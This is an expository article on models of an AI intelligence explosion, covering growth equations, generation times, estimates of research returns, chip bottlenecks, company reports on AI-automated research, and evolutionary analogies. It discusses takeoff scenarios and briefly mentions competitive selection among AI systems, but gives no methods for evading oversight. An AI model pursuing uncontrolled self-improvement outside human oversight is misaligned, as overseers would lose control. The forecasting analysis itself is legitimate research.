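Papers define r differently, so it helps to check the definition before comparing them. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, called p here, while other writers use it for the ratio λ/β. The difference is easy to overlook because both quantities pass 1 at the same point. But if λ is 0.6 and r is 1.2, the infinity comes at 93 months when r is the exponent and at 179 months when r is the ratio.

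Feedback still speeds up growth when r is below 1. If computing power grows at a steady rate, the AI workforce in the model eventually grows exponentially, 1/(1 − r) times as fast as computing power, or four times as fast at r = 0.75. This is the same multiplier as in Yudkowsky's fizzling chain reaction, with r in place of k. The growth would still end if companies stopped adding computers.

An AI can also use its intelligence to get more computing power. Hoffman considers an AI that divides its effort between improving its software and earning money to buy hardware at a fixed price. Suppose its intelligence is S^0.6 × H^0.6, where S is the quality of its software and H is the amount of its hardware. Each input alone has diminishing returns, so improving only one gives slower than exponential growth. But the exponents add up to 1.2, so if the AI improves both together, both reach infinity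 in finite time. The price of real hardware would not stay fixed if one buyer's demand grew that fast, but the example shows why diminishing returns in software research do not by themselves rule out faster than exponential growth.

Ord calls the software-only version a "labour explosion" because A measures efficiency. An infinity in this model would mean unlimited numbers of AI researchers no more intelligent than the first. He regards the model as a kind of lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence. Modelling that would require choosing a measure of intelligence, and nobody agrees on one.

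### Designers that run on their own chips

The speed explosion, in which AI systems design the chips they run on, is the case p = 2, because each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 18 months, the total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 18 / (1 − ½) = 36 months

In Jones's terms, nobody duplicates anyone's work (λ = 1) and ideas never get harder to find (β = 0).

The second assumption is false for chips, because each doubling in Moore's law took about 14% more research than the one before. If designers double in speed each time, correcting the assumption means that each doubling takes 57% as long as the last instead of 50%, and the total time for all the doublings rises only from 36 months to 42.

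Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed slower hardware progress and included the cost of the machines. In his model, the price of computing halves every four years when only human computer scientists work on it, and this rate rises in proportion to the size of the whole research community, people and machines together. If each year's budget could buy, at the initial price, as much research capacity as all human computer scientists provide, the community would become infinite in less than five years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11 years, and with a hundredth, between 21 and 22. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait only about five times as long, because falling prices soon matter more than the budget.

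Solomonoff guessed that 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain would match the computer science community. They would have cost $100 billion in 1985, and he expected the price to fall to $100 million in forty years. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later. He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and that continued exponential improvement in hardware was partly a matter of faith. But he thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

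In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that human researchers keep working at a steady pace while the contribution from computers grows with their speed. His equation for computer speed V is dV/dt = V × (1 + V), in units where V = 1 means that computers contribute as much as people. This has the same form as Bostrom's equation with falling recalcitrance and an outside team that keeps helping. The table shows what happens if people alone would double chip speed every 18 months.

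| Computers' contribution, compared with people's | Time for the next doubling | Time until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.7 months | 10 years |
| 10% | 15.7 months | 5.2 years |
| 100% | 7.5 months | 1.5 years |

In this model, when computers contribute a tenth as much as people, the doubling time has barely changed, although little more than five years remain. Progress should therefore follow a long, steady exponential before the self-improvement loop takes over, and also if it never does, so such a trend is poor evidence either way.

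Moravec had assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor, as if innovations never made one another obsolete. He considered this "surely too optimistic" and tried weaker versions, most of which still produced an infinity. An infinity still occurs if computing power grows only as the square of knowledge, for example because the speed and number of computers each rise in proportion to it. If computing power merely rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential.

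### Faster than exponential, without an infinity

The equation dA/dt = kA^p has no room for growth that accelerates forever but stays finite, because every p above 1 leads to an infinity. Ord argues that this is a side effect of using a power of A. He replaces it with any function f(A) and asks how long A takes to climb without limit. The speed at each level is f(A), so each small step dA takes dA/f(A), and the total time is the sum of these steps:

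t\* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, A becomes infinite at a definite date. The integral is finite for f(A) = A² but not for f(A) = A log A. Growth in the second case is still faster than any exponential, because A log A outgrows every multiple of A. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows doubly exponentially. If each period is the time the logarithm takes to double, A goes from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Moravec had found nearly the same curve in 2003, along with still faster ones that also stay finite.

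Ord thinks such an equation could describe AI research if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A, because they benefit slightly from one another's work. But he considers the range between exponential growth and an infinity narrow in continuous equations like these, because even a small effect from duplicated work or harder problems could push growth out of it.

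A curve that never reaches infinity in finite time can still stay ahead of one that does for most of the way. Suppose f(A) is proportional to A log A, A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The next four doublings take 7.0, 5.0, 3.9 and 3.2 months, compared with 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 and 6.9 months for the curve with p = 1.2. The p = 1.2 curve reaches infinity after 93 months. By then the A log A curve has been ahead for almost all of that time and has doubled about 210 times, which multiplies capability by a number with 64 digits.

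### Why the generation time matters

These equations also treat improvement as continuous, whereas AI systems improve in separate generations, each of which takes time. Suppose an AI at level A produces a successor at level A + A² and each generation takes a year. If the first AI is at level 1, the next five are at levels 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², also starting at 1, reaches infinity at the end of the first year. The version with steps grows doubly exponentially but is finite in every year, because only finitely many steps have happened by then and each adds a finite amount.

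This holds however large the steps are, as long as the generation time stays above some minimum. For an infinity, the loop has to go around infinitely often in a finite time. Ord proves that this happens under exactly two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total, however small each one is.

Even very large improvements cannot make A reach infinity in finite time if the generation times don't shrink fast enough. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the first one's time, and each multiplies A by 2^A. The generation times add up without limit, so A is finite at every date. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of the first one's time and adds only 1/n to A, but A reaches infinity in finite time.

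If the first generation takes a year in both examples, the hundredth takes 3.65 days in the first and 3.49 days in the second. That difference is too small to show which loop is heading for infinity. The second would take about a hundred years to reach it, and its capability would be unimpressive for nearly all of that time, so an infinity in a formula is also a poor guide to danger.

The doubling time cannot replace the generation time in these conditions. In the loop that goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, each jump takes a year but contains more doublings than the last, so the doubling time shrinks towards zero. The LessWrong post *cs 2881r week 6 recursive self improvement* instead multiplies intelligence by the same factor in less and less time, which produces a hyperbola.

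Solomonoff's model meets both conditions because faster chips shorten each round of chip design. But if the first round takes 18 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the tenth takes about a day and the twentieth 90 seconds. If each round also needs six months to build and equip a factory, the first four doublings take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months. Growth then settles into an exponential that doubles every six months, four times as fast as at the start, instead of becoming infinite in a finite time.

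Ord finds it very unlikely that generation times can come close to zero. Feedback loops in AI research take decades for a successor to the present method of printing chips, months for better ways to train a model from scratch, and seconds for rewriting the software around a finished model. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the slower ones don't improve. Once generations have a minimum length, superexponential growth normally continues without reaching infinity in a finite time.

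### Four phases of an explosion

Ord puts these limits together in a sequence that he considers plausible:

1. Human researchers drive progress, which is exponential at a moderate rate.
2. AI systems take over more of the research and the generation time falls, so growth is superexponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Research is fully automated, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
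4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve turns out to be the lower part of an S.

Suppose that every generation doubles capability, that the first takes 12 months, and that each later one takes 10% less time than the one before until the generation time reaches a minimum of one month. The minimum has no effect during the first 24 generations, which take about 110 months and multiply capability 17 million times. After that, capability doubles once a month, so it has doubled 33 times in total by month 120. Without the minimum, it would become infinite at that point.

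The third phase happens only if the generation time stops falling before capability nears the ceiling. If the ceiling in this example were a thousand times the starting level, capability would reach it after about 78 months, when a generation still took more than four months.

Nobody knows where the limit to self-improvement is, and there may be several. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Silicon chips may reach their limit far below what physics allows, and neural networks may reach theirs far below what the best possible software could do. Training data contain little about some subjects. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would stop only at perfect intelligence, since it might stop much lower, and different explosions might stop at different levels.

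### What measurements can detect

In the equation with a fixed exponent, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% means that p is above 1 and that capability will become infinite at a finite time. But in Ord's example the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, so capability roughly follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is always finite. Compounded monthly, those rates would still raise capability about 310-fold in the first year.

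Calculating p from each pair of neighbouring months reveals the mistake. The first pair gives an exponent of about 8.3, the second 3.2 and the third 2.1. After a year the estimate has fallen to about 1.1. It keeps approaching 1 but always stays above it, so every estimate wrongly implies that growth will reach infinity in a finite time.

It would also be a mistake to rule out an explosion because a loop's exponent is below 1 today. The exponent could pass 1 later, for example if better AI shortens a step that had slowed the whole loop. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on f(A) at every level above the present one, including levels that nobody has seen. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, local measurements can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. He still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an exponent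 below 1 as some evidence against it.

Measurement error makes it harder to tell whether the exponent is above or below 1 when it is close to 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, a thousandfold gain takes about 12 years with an exponent of 0.95 and about eight and a half years with an exponent of 1.05. At 0.95 each doubling takes longer than the last, while at 1.05 the curve reaches infinity after 29 years, yet the second doublings differ in length by less than a month.

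Most decisions about AI depend on how much more capable AI systems will be in the next few years, not on whether a formula reaches infinity. Local measurements are more useful for estimating that near-term progress, provided the relationship they capture lasts that long. If p is around 1.2, it makes little practical difference whether the curve stops heading toward infinity after a millionfold gain or a billionfold one.

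Generation time deserves at least as much attention as the exponent. Ord suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for training models from scratch and for the reinforcement learning that follows. A company can find these times in its own records without deciding how to measure intelligence.

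## Whether AI research gives returns that high

If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software progress would accelerate only if the returns to research, r, were above 1. Nobody has observed research of this kind, so economists estimate r from years when people did the research. The usual shortcut is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, r is 2. The shortcut works only if efficiency has been growing steadily. Any forecast based on it is also open to the Lucas critique, which is that a relationship estimated under past conditions may not hold when those conditions change.

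### Estimates from software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r for five kinds of software. Their best data, from the chess program Stockfish, gave an estimate of 0.825. They report 90% intervals for the other four.

| Software | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed to learn a task) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
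| SAT solvers, which check whether logical conditions can all hold at once | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. Erdil and his co-authors also warn that dividing growth rates probably overestimates the returns for chess by a large margin.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, reduces these results to a single value of r, about 1.25, and sets λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, to 0.4. If the first doubling of efficiency under full automation takes a year, a thousandfold gain takes about 8 years when r is 1.25 and about 13 years when r is 0.825. With the higher r, efficiency reaches infinity after 18.5 years, while with the lower r, its growth keeps slowing. Whether r is above or below 1 therefore matters much less in the first decade than in the long run.

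*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns and significantly speed up AI progress. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, models the size of the speed-up in more detail. Both papers rely heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

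Ho, one of the three who made the chess estimate, is more doubtful. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, he and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their estimates put much of the probability above 1, but the ranges also included values below 1. They add that the available measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect.

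For language models, even how fast efficiency grows is uncertain. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collected estimates of how much less computing power companies need each year to reach the same capability. They estimated that research effort grows about threefold a year, since staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The last column of the table shows the ratio of the two growth rates.

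| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. An estimate that leaves out the later stages misses part of the progress, but there is little data on how much computing power companies have used for training since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure, which puts r exactly at the threshold of 1.

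### Chips as a bottleneck

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power went into the final training of its models, and the rest went into experiments. A million AI researchers would achieve little more than a thousand would if they spent most of their time waiting for results.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Taxis and drivers have an elasticity near 0, because a second driver adds nothing if there is only one taxi. Enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other if σ is above 1, but below 1 the scarce input caps output. The table uses the economists' standard formula and assumes that researchers and chips matter equally at the start. The number of researchers then rises a thousandfold while the number of chips stays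 the same.

| σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold |

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A company that can easily swap labour for chips will change its mix when their relative price changes. In the paper's baseline model, labour and chips were strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion. Its alternative model accounts for the rising cost of experiments at the scale of the largest models. In that model, σ was close to 0, so extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips.

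The data on wages and research computing were poor, and the answer depends on the choice of model. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Past growth is also an unhelpful guide because companies expanded their staff and their chips at similar rates, so there has been no period in which the number of researchers grew a thousandfold and the number of chips did not.

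One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software frees up chips. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. This helps only if companies can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. If they have to test ideas at the scale of their largest models, and those models keep growing, the larger experiments use up the saving.

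Better judgement could also reduce the need for experiments. METR interviewed two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. An AI system that could predict which ideas would fail would make more progress with the same chips. But this requires AI that is better than people at choosing experiments, not just cheaper or more numerous.

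Chips may limit what companies can do with a discovery as well as how quickly they make it. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A above 10 adds nothing until the company has more chips. A more hopeful explanation may be that researchers found methods that suit large models because their employers were building them. They might find other methods if the supply of chips stopped growing.

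Incomplete automation would cause a similar problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. In this model, better technology lets each chip do more AI research and shrinks the share of tasks left to people. The second effect matters most once AI labour is plentiful, because adding copies of an AI system doesn't help with tasks it can't do. If people must do 20% of the tasks and every fourfold improvement halves that share, a sixteenfold improvement still leaves them with 5%. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it covers only part of the problem.

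AI may also quickly improve one part of training until another part limits further progress, the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", especially from work whose results are quick to check.

A company could settle much of this by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in the experiment, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

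### What AI companies report

The companies have published more about how much research AI does than about how much faster research has become. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says its staff went from copying short pieces of code from chatbots to using agents that write entire files. AI wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues cite two more figures from Anthropic. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared research decisions by its staff with those by Claude, Claude's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

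Anthropic also estimates the share of research that its AI systems complete with only high-level supervision. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* gives this share as 26% in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. If that 26% of the work used to take 26% of the time and now takes none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% remains. The true gain may be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people spend time checking the results.

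In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In September, it reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. A company chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

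All these figures are self-reported, and most measure how much the companies use AI. They are good evidence that use has risen quickly, since companies rarely pay that much for tools their researchers find useless, but weaker evidence about the speed of research. Writing eight times as much code doesn't necessarily lead to eight times as many discoveries. Naam's reading of OpenAI's data is also that the length of the research tasks the company's models could complete grew slowly from June to October.

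Outside tests show a smaller contribution from AI. METR set six AI models to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. Each model started from an advanced version of the code and could spend up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that agents have made only small contributions so far. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain, though it considers that estimate very uncertain.

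Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the lower branches. The agent's first results look impressive because many easy improvements are available, but the results tail off as those run out. A slightly more capable agent would get another burst of results. By this account, early successes are weak evidence of how AI would do on the harder improvements that people still make.

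System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, also report uneven results. Recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but rarely succeeded at complex debugging.

### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available numbers to ask whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

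strength of the loop = r × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency)

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and one unit of efficiency is an increase by a factor of e (about 2.7). Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1.

They set r at 1. For the last quantity, they compared models' index scores with the computing power used to train them and got about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in computing power, or 4.5 points for each doubling. They assumed that doubling efficiency is worth as much as doubling computing power. The loop therefore passes the threshold if each index point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

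The figure of 6.5 roughly fits the recent trend. If efficiency triples each year and training compute grows four- to fivefold, the index should rise by 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI has measured. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, the index should rise by about 25. The measured rise therefore gives some support to the threefold estimate, and so to an r near 1, as long as 6.5 is about right.

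Cunningham and colleagues estimate an upper limit on the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Anthropic's first coding agent in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's technical staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

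The true figure is probably lower still. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and in a wider METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Labour is also only one input to research. If it accounts for a third of research spending, the share given by one estimate, making it four times as productive raises total research effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

But the comparison is sensitive to r, which could easily differ from 1. The required gain falls as r rises:

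| r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 0.825 (chess) | 19% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 1.25 | 12% |
| 1.9 | 8% |

With an r of 1.9 and the full fourfold gain, the loop would already be past the threshold. The 9% gain per point is also an average over a year and a half in which AI became much more useful for research. If the entire fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points brought a 19% gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak at present but getting stronger, and that self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future.

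METR's study inside Anthropic, which attributed a recent doubling in the pace of progress mostly to AI, is better evidence than a survey of engineers because it concerns progress itself. It still doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. A loop with a strength of 0.5 eventually doubles the speed of progress and then adds no further acceleration, like Yudkowsky's fizzling chain reaction. A loop strong enough to cause an explosion would also pass through a doubling first. A second doubling without a matching increase in staff or chips would be much harder to explain with a weak loop.

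Acceleration could also stay within a narrow range of skills. AI might become very good at making training more efficient, because a computer can check the result, without improving as quickly at work that is harder to judge. The loop needs only the first skill, so algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate while the effect on the economy remained limited, at least until some discovery extended the gains to other work.

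### Slower loops through chips and money

All of this assumes that AI improves only software. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip-technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip-production loop, it helps make more of them. The paper calls an intelligence explosion a software explosion if the first loop alone is enough to drive it, an AI-technology explosion if it needs the first two, and a full-stack explosion if it needs all three.

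The feedback loops differ greatly in how long each cycle takes. A better program can run on existing chips immediately, though training a large new model from scratch takes months. A better chip design is useful only after a factory has made the chips and a company has installed them. Producing more chips than existing factories can make requires new factories, which take years to build. A takeoff that depended on chip production would therefore give people more warning than a software explosion, and the factory construction would be hard to hide.

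Revenue also creates feedback loops. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which produce more capable AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues worked out in 2026 how such loops combine, and Cunningham and colleagues apply their result. Loops that are too weak alone can be strong enough together because their strengths add up, much as software and hardware did in Hoffman's example.

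By a rough calculation, this could matter soon. At 9% a point, the software loop has a strength of about 0.6. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, or about 8% for every point on the Epoch index. If better models caused all of that growth and companies spent it on training, the loop through revenue would have a strength of about 0.5, bringing the total to just above 1. Both figures are probably too high. Companies also pay for chips largely with investors' money, and prices would rise if they all tried to buy more at once. Still, a software loop too weak to cause an explosion on its own could be part of a wider process that accelerates.

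This process would need chips to remain available. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that total AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Cunningham and colleagues mention power shortages, capital shortages and politics as possible limits. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

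### A forecast of tenfold faster progress

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) takes the possibility of an explosion more seriously than the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues might suggest. It was published on 28 September 2026 by 22 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (*Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026).

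One argument for high returns starts from the size of the workforce. A few thousand people work on the most advanced AI today. Once AI systems match leading experts, a single company's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least several million such workers. GovAI's summary says preliminary evidence suggests the resulting feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

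According to 董's Chinese news report *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper cites central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9 from three fields of AI research. If companies fully automate AI research and returns stay in that range, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

Suppose, in Jones's growth model, that r is 1.5, λ is 0.6 and the loop starts at today's pace. If efficiency now triples each year, progress becomes ten times as fast after 4.4 years. If it now grows tenfold each year, this takes 2.1 years. To get there in a year and a half, as this forecast does, the loop needs higher returns or a head start from the sudden arrival of millions of AI researchers. The head start is plausible if those researchers are useful without a matching increase in chips, so the forecast depends on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu could not determine.

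Training time is another obstacle to progress. Exame reports that the paper lists it alongside shortages of data and computing power, because a large model takes three months or more to train. At ten times today's pace, the field would make two and a half years' worth of progress during a three-month training run, and the model would be out of date before it was finished. Ord's generation time therefore limits this forecast, and progress could stay that fast only if companies shortened their training runs or made most of their improvements without training a new model.

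Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point, though they do not claim that the explosion has begun. This is compatible with the result of Cunningham and colleagues, because that paper asks whether today's partly automated research can sustain its own acceleration, while Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after full automation and use higher returns. IFP, an American policy institute, examined the same question as Chan and colleagues after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July for the ability to slow automated AI research. It found that the evidence supports rapid progress towards full automation, but that people understand much less about how much this would speed up AI.

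METR's findings from Anthropic have since led several forecasters to expect faster progress. Paul Christiano, who had long argued for a gradual takeoff, now expects capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He explained why in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, but thinks many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier. He adds that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move such dates a long way.

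## Natural selection as a model of AI progress

Life on Earth took several billion years to produce a species that builds computers. Forecasters apply this history to AI in three different ways.

Some people expect AI to improve in small, slow steps because intelligence evolved through small changes over a very long time. Kurzweil treats biology and technology as one accelerating process and applies the same growth law to both. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies natural selection to AI systems themselves, which differ from one another, compete for users and spread at different rates.

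Yudkowsky objects to using natural selection as a guide to the pace of AI progress and to treating the two as parts of a single accelerating curve. He argues that natural selection has no foresight, that it builds complex designs one dependent step at a time, and that the brains it produced did not change how it works. AI research differs in all these respects, so the speed of evolution is a poor basis for forecasting the speed of AI progress. These objections do not undermine Hendrycks's use of the model, which relies on competition between AI systems, because they can compete however fast they improve.

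### How quickly a useful mutation spreads

Yudkowsky supports his view of evolution with two standard formulas from population genetics. He explains them in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a 2007 essay that the website Read the Sequences reproduces. Suppose that carriers of a new mutation have, on average, 1 + s times as many children as everyone else in a population of N. Then

chance that the mutation spreads to the whole population ≈ 2s

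generations it needs, if it does spread ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

| Advantage (s) | Population (N) | Chance of spreading | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100,000 | 6% | 768 |
| 3% | 500,000 | 6% | 875 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 2% | 2,763 |

A new mutation has a low chance of spreading because it starts as a single copy, and its first few carriers may die without offspring through bad luck. Population size makes no difference at that stage.

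The number of generations follows from a logistic curve. If x is the share of the population that carries the mutation, then dx/dt = s × x × (1 − x), and the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x) rises by s in each generation. That logarithm is about −ln(N) when one individual carries the mutation and about +ln(N) when all but one do, so the mutation takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread from the first point to the second.

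Even a large advantage can take a long time to spread. In a population of a million with one copying error per hundred million DNA letters, a particular mutation occurs about once in a hundred generations. If it gives a 3% advantage, each occurrence has a 6% chance of spreading, so it takes about 17 occurrences on average, or 1,700 generations, before one succeeds. That copy then takes another 921 generations to spread through the population. In a species with 25 years between generations, the whole process takes about 65,000 years.

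These formulas count generations rather than years, and Hendrycks points out that this distinction is crucial for AI. The table converts the 768 generations from the example into time.

| Time per generation | Time for 768 generations |
|---|---|
| 25 years (people) | 19,200 years |
| 3 months (a large training run) | 192 years |
| 1 day | 2.1 years |
| 1 minute | 12.8 hours |

Hendrycks imagines AI systems that modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At that rate, blind selection could do in a day what takes a mammal species many thousands of years. So even if AI develops exactly as species do, we can't infer its pace from theirs unless its generations are as long.

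AI developers don't have to wait for an improvement to spread the way a gene does. A company that finds a better training method can use it in every later model, and its competitors can copy it. Yudkowsky compares a gene to a carmaker that has no investors or imitators and must sell each car to buy the parts for 1.01 more cars.

In the NanoGPT training contest, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of 4.4% each. If each had been a gene with a 4.4% advantage that spread through a population of 100,000 before the next one appeared, the series would have taken about 43,000 generations.

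### Designs with parts that depend on each other

Selection is slower still when one mutation is useful only with another, because the second is unlikely to spread until the first is common. Suppose that mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals that also carry mutation A. If 1% of the population carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, so its chance of spreading is 0.1%, instead of the 10% it would be if everyone carried A.

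A later version of A may then depend on B, and so on. The result can be a mechanism that fails if any part is missing, even though each step was useful when it occurred. If each step takes a thousand generations, a hundred successive steps take 100,000 generations, or 2.5 million years for humans. Yudkowsky observes that a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

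This limit applies only to chains of dependent changes. Mutations that are useful on their own can spread at the same time, so a species may improve in many small ways while still being unable to evolve a complex new organ.

A programmer can write one part of a program because another part, not yet written, will need it, but selection cannot favour a mutation for what it will make possible later. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the freely rotating wheel, which has evolved only a handful of times. One example is ATP synthase, a tiny rotating machine that produces the molecule cells use for energy. Free rotation is very efficient, but a limb halfway to becoming a wheel is likely to be worse than an ordinary limb, so there is no series of useful steps from one to the other. Animals may also lack wheels because wheels are little use on rough ground, so the example is better as an illustration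 than as proof.

Natural selection doesn't always favour the best available design. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reviews a biological model in which a mediocre design can displace a much better one if mutations do less harm to the mediocre one. Suppose one design has a fitness of 2, meaning two offspring per individual, but mutations in two of its traits usually make the offspring less fit. Another has a fitness of only 1.2 but tolerates changes ten times as large. By the paper's formula, the first population shrinks by 24% per generation and the second grows by 9%. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect.

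Yudkowsky infers from this that each advance in intelligence should be no harder for engineers than it was for natural selection. Selection has a head start of hundreds of millions of years, but he finds this less intimidating because 875 generations may yield only one gene with a 3% advantage.

The inference is reasonable, but it sets only an upper limit on the difficulty. The early steps towards human intelligence might be far easier for engineers than for natural selection, and the later steps only slightly easier. Progress could then slow near human level even though engineers were faster throughout. Yudkowsky considers this possible but improbable without specific evidence for this unevenness. He also acknowledges that biology is still ahead in some ways, since nobody can build a self-replicating machine the size of a butterfly. The slowness of evolution is a bad reason to expect slow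 progress in AI, but it doesn't show that progress will be fast.

### Improving the process of improvement

Foresight makes each step quicker. For a fast takeoff, it matters more whether the steps also improve whatever produces the next step.

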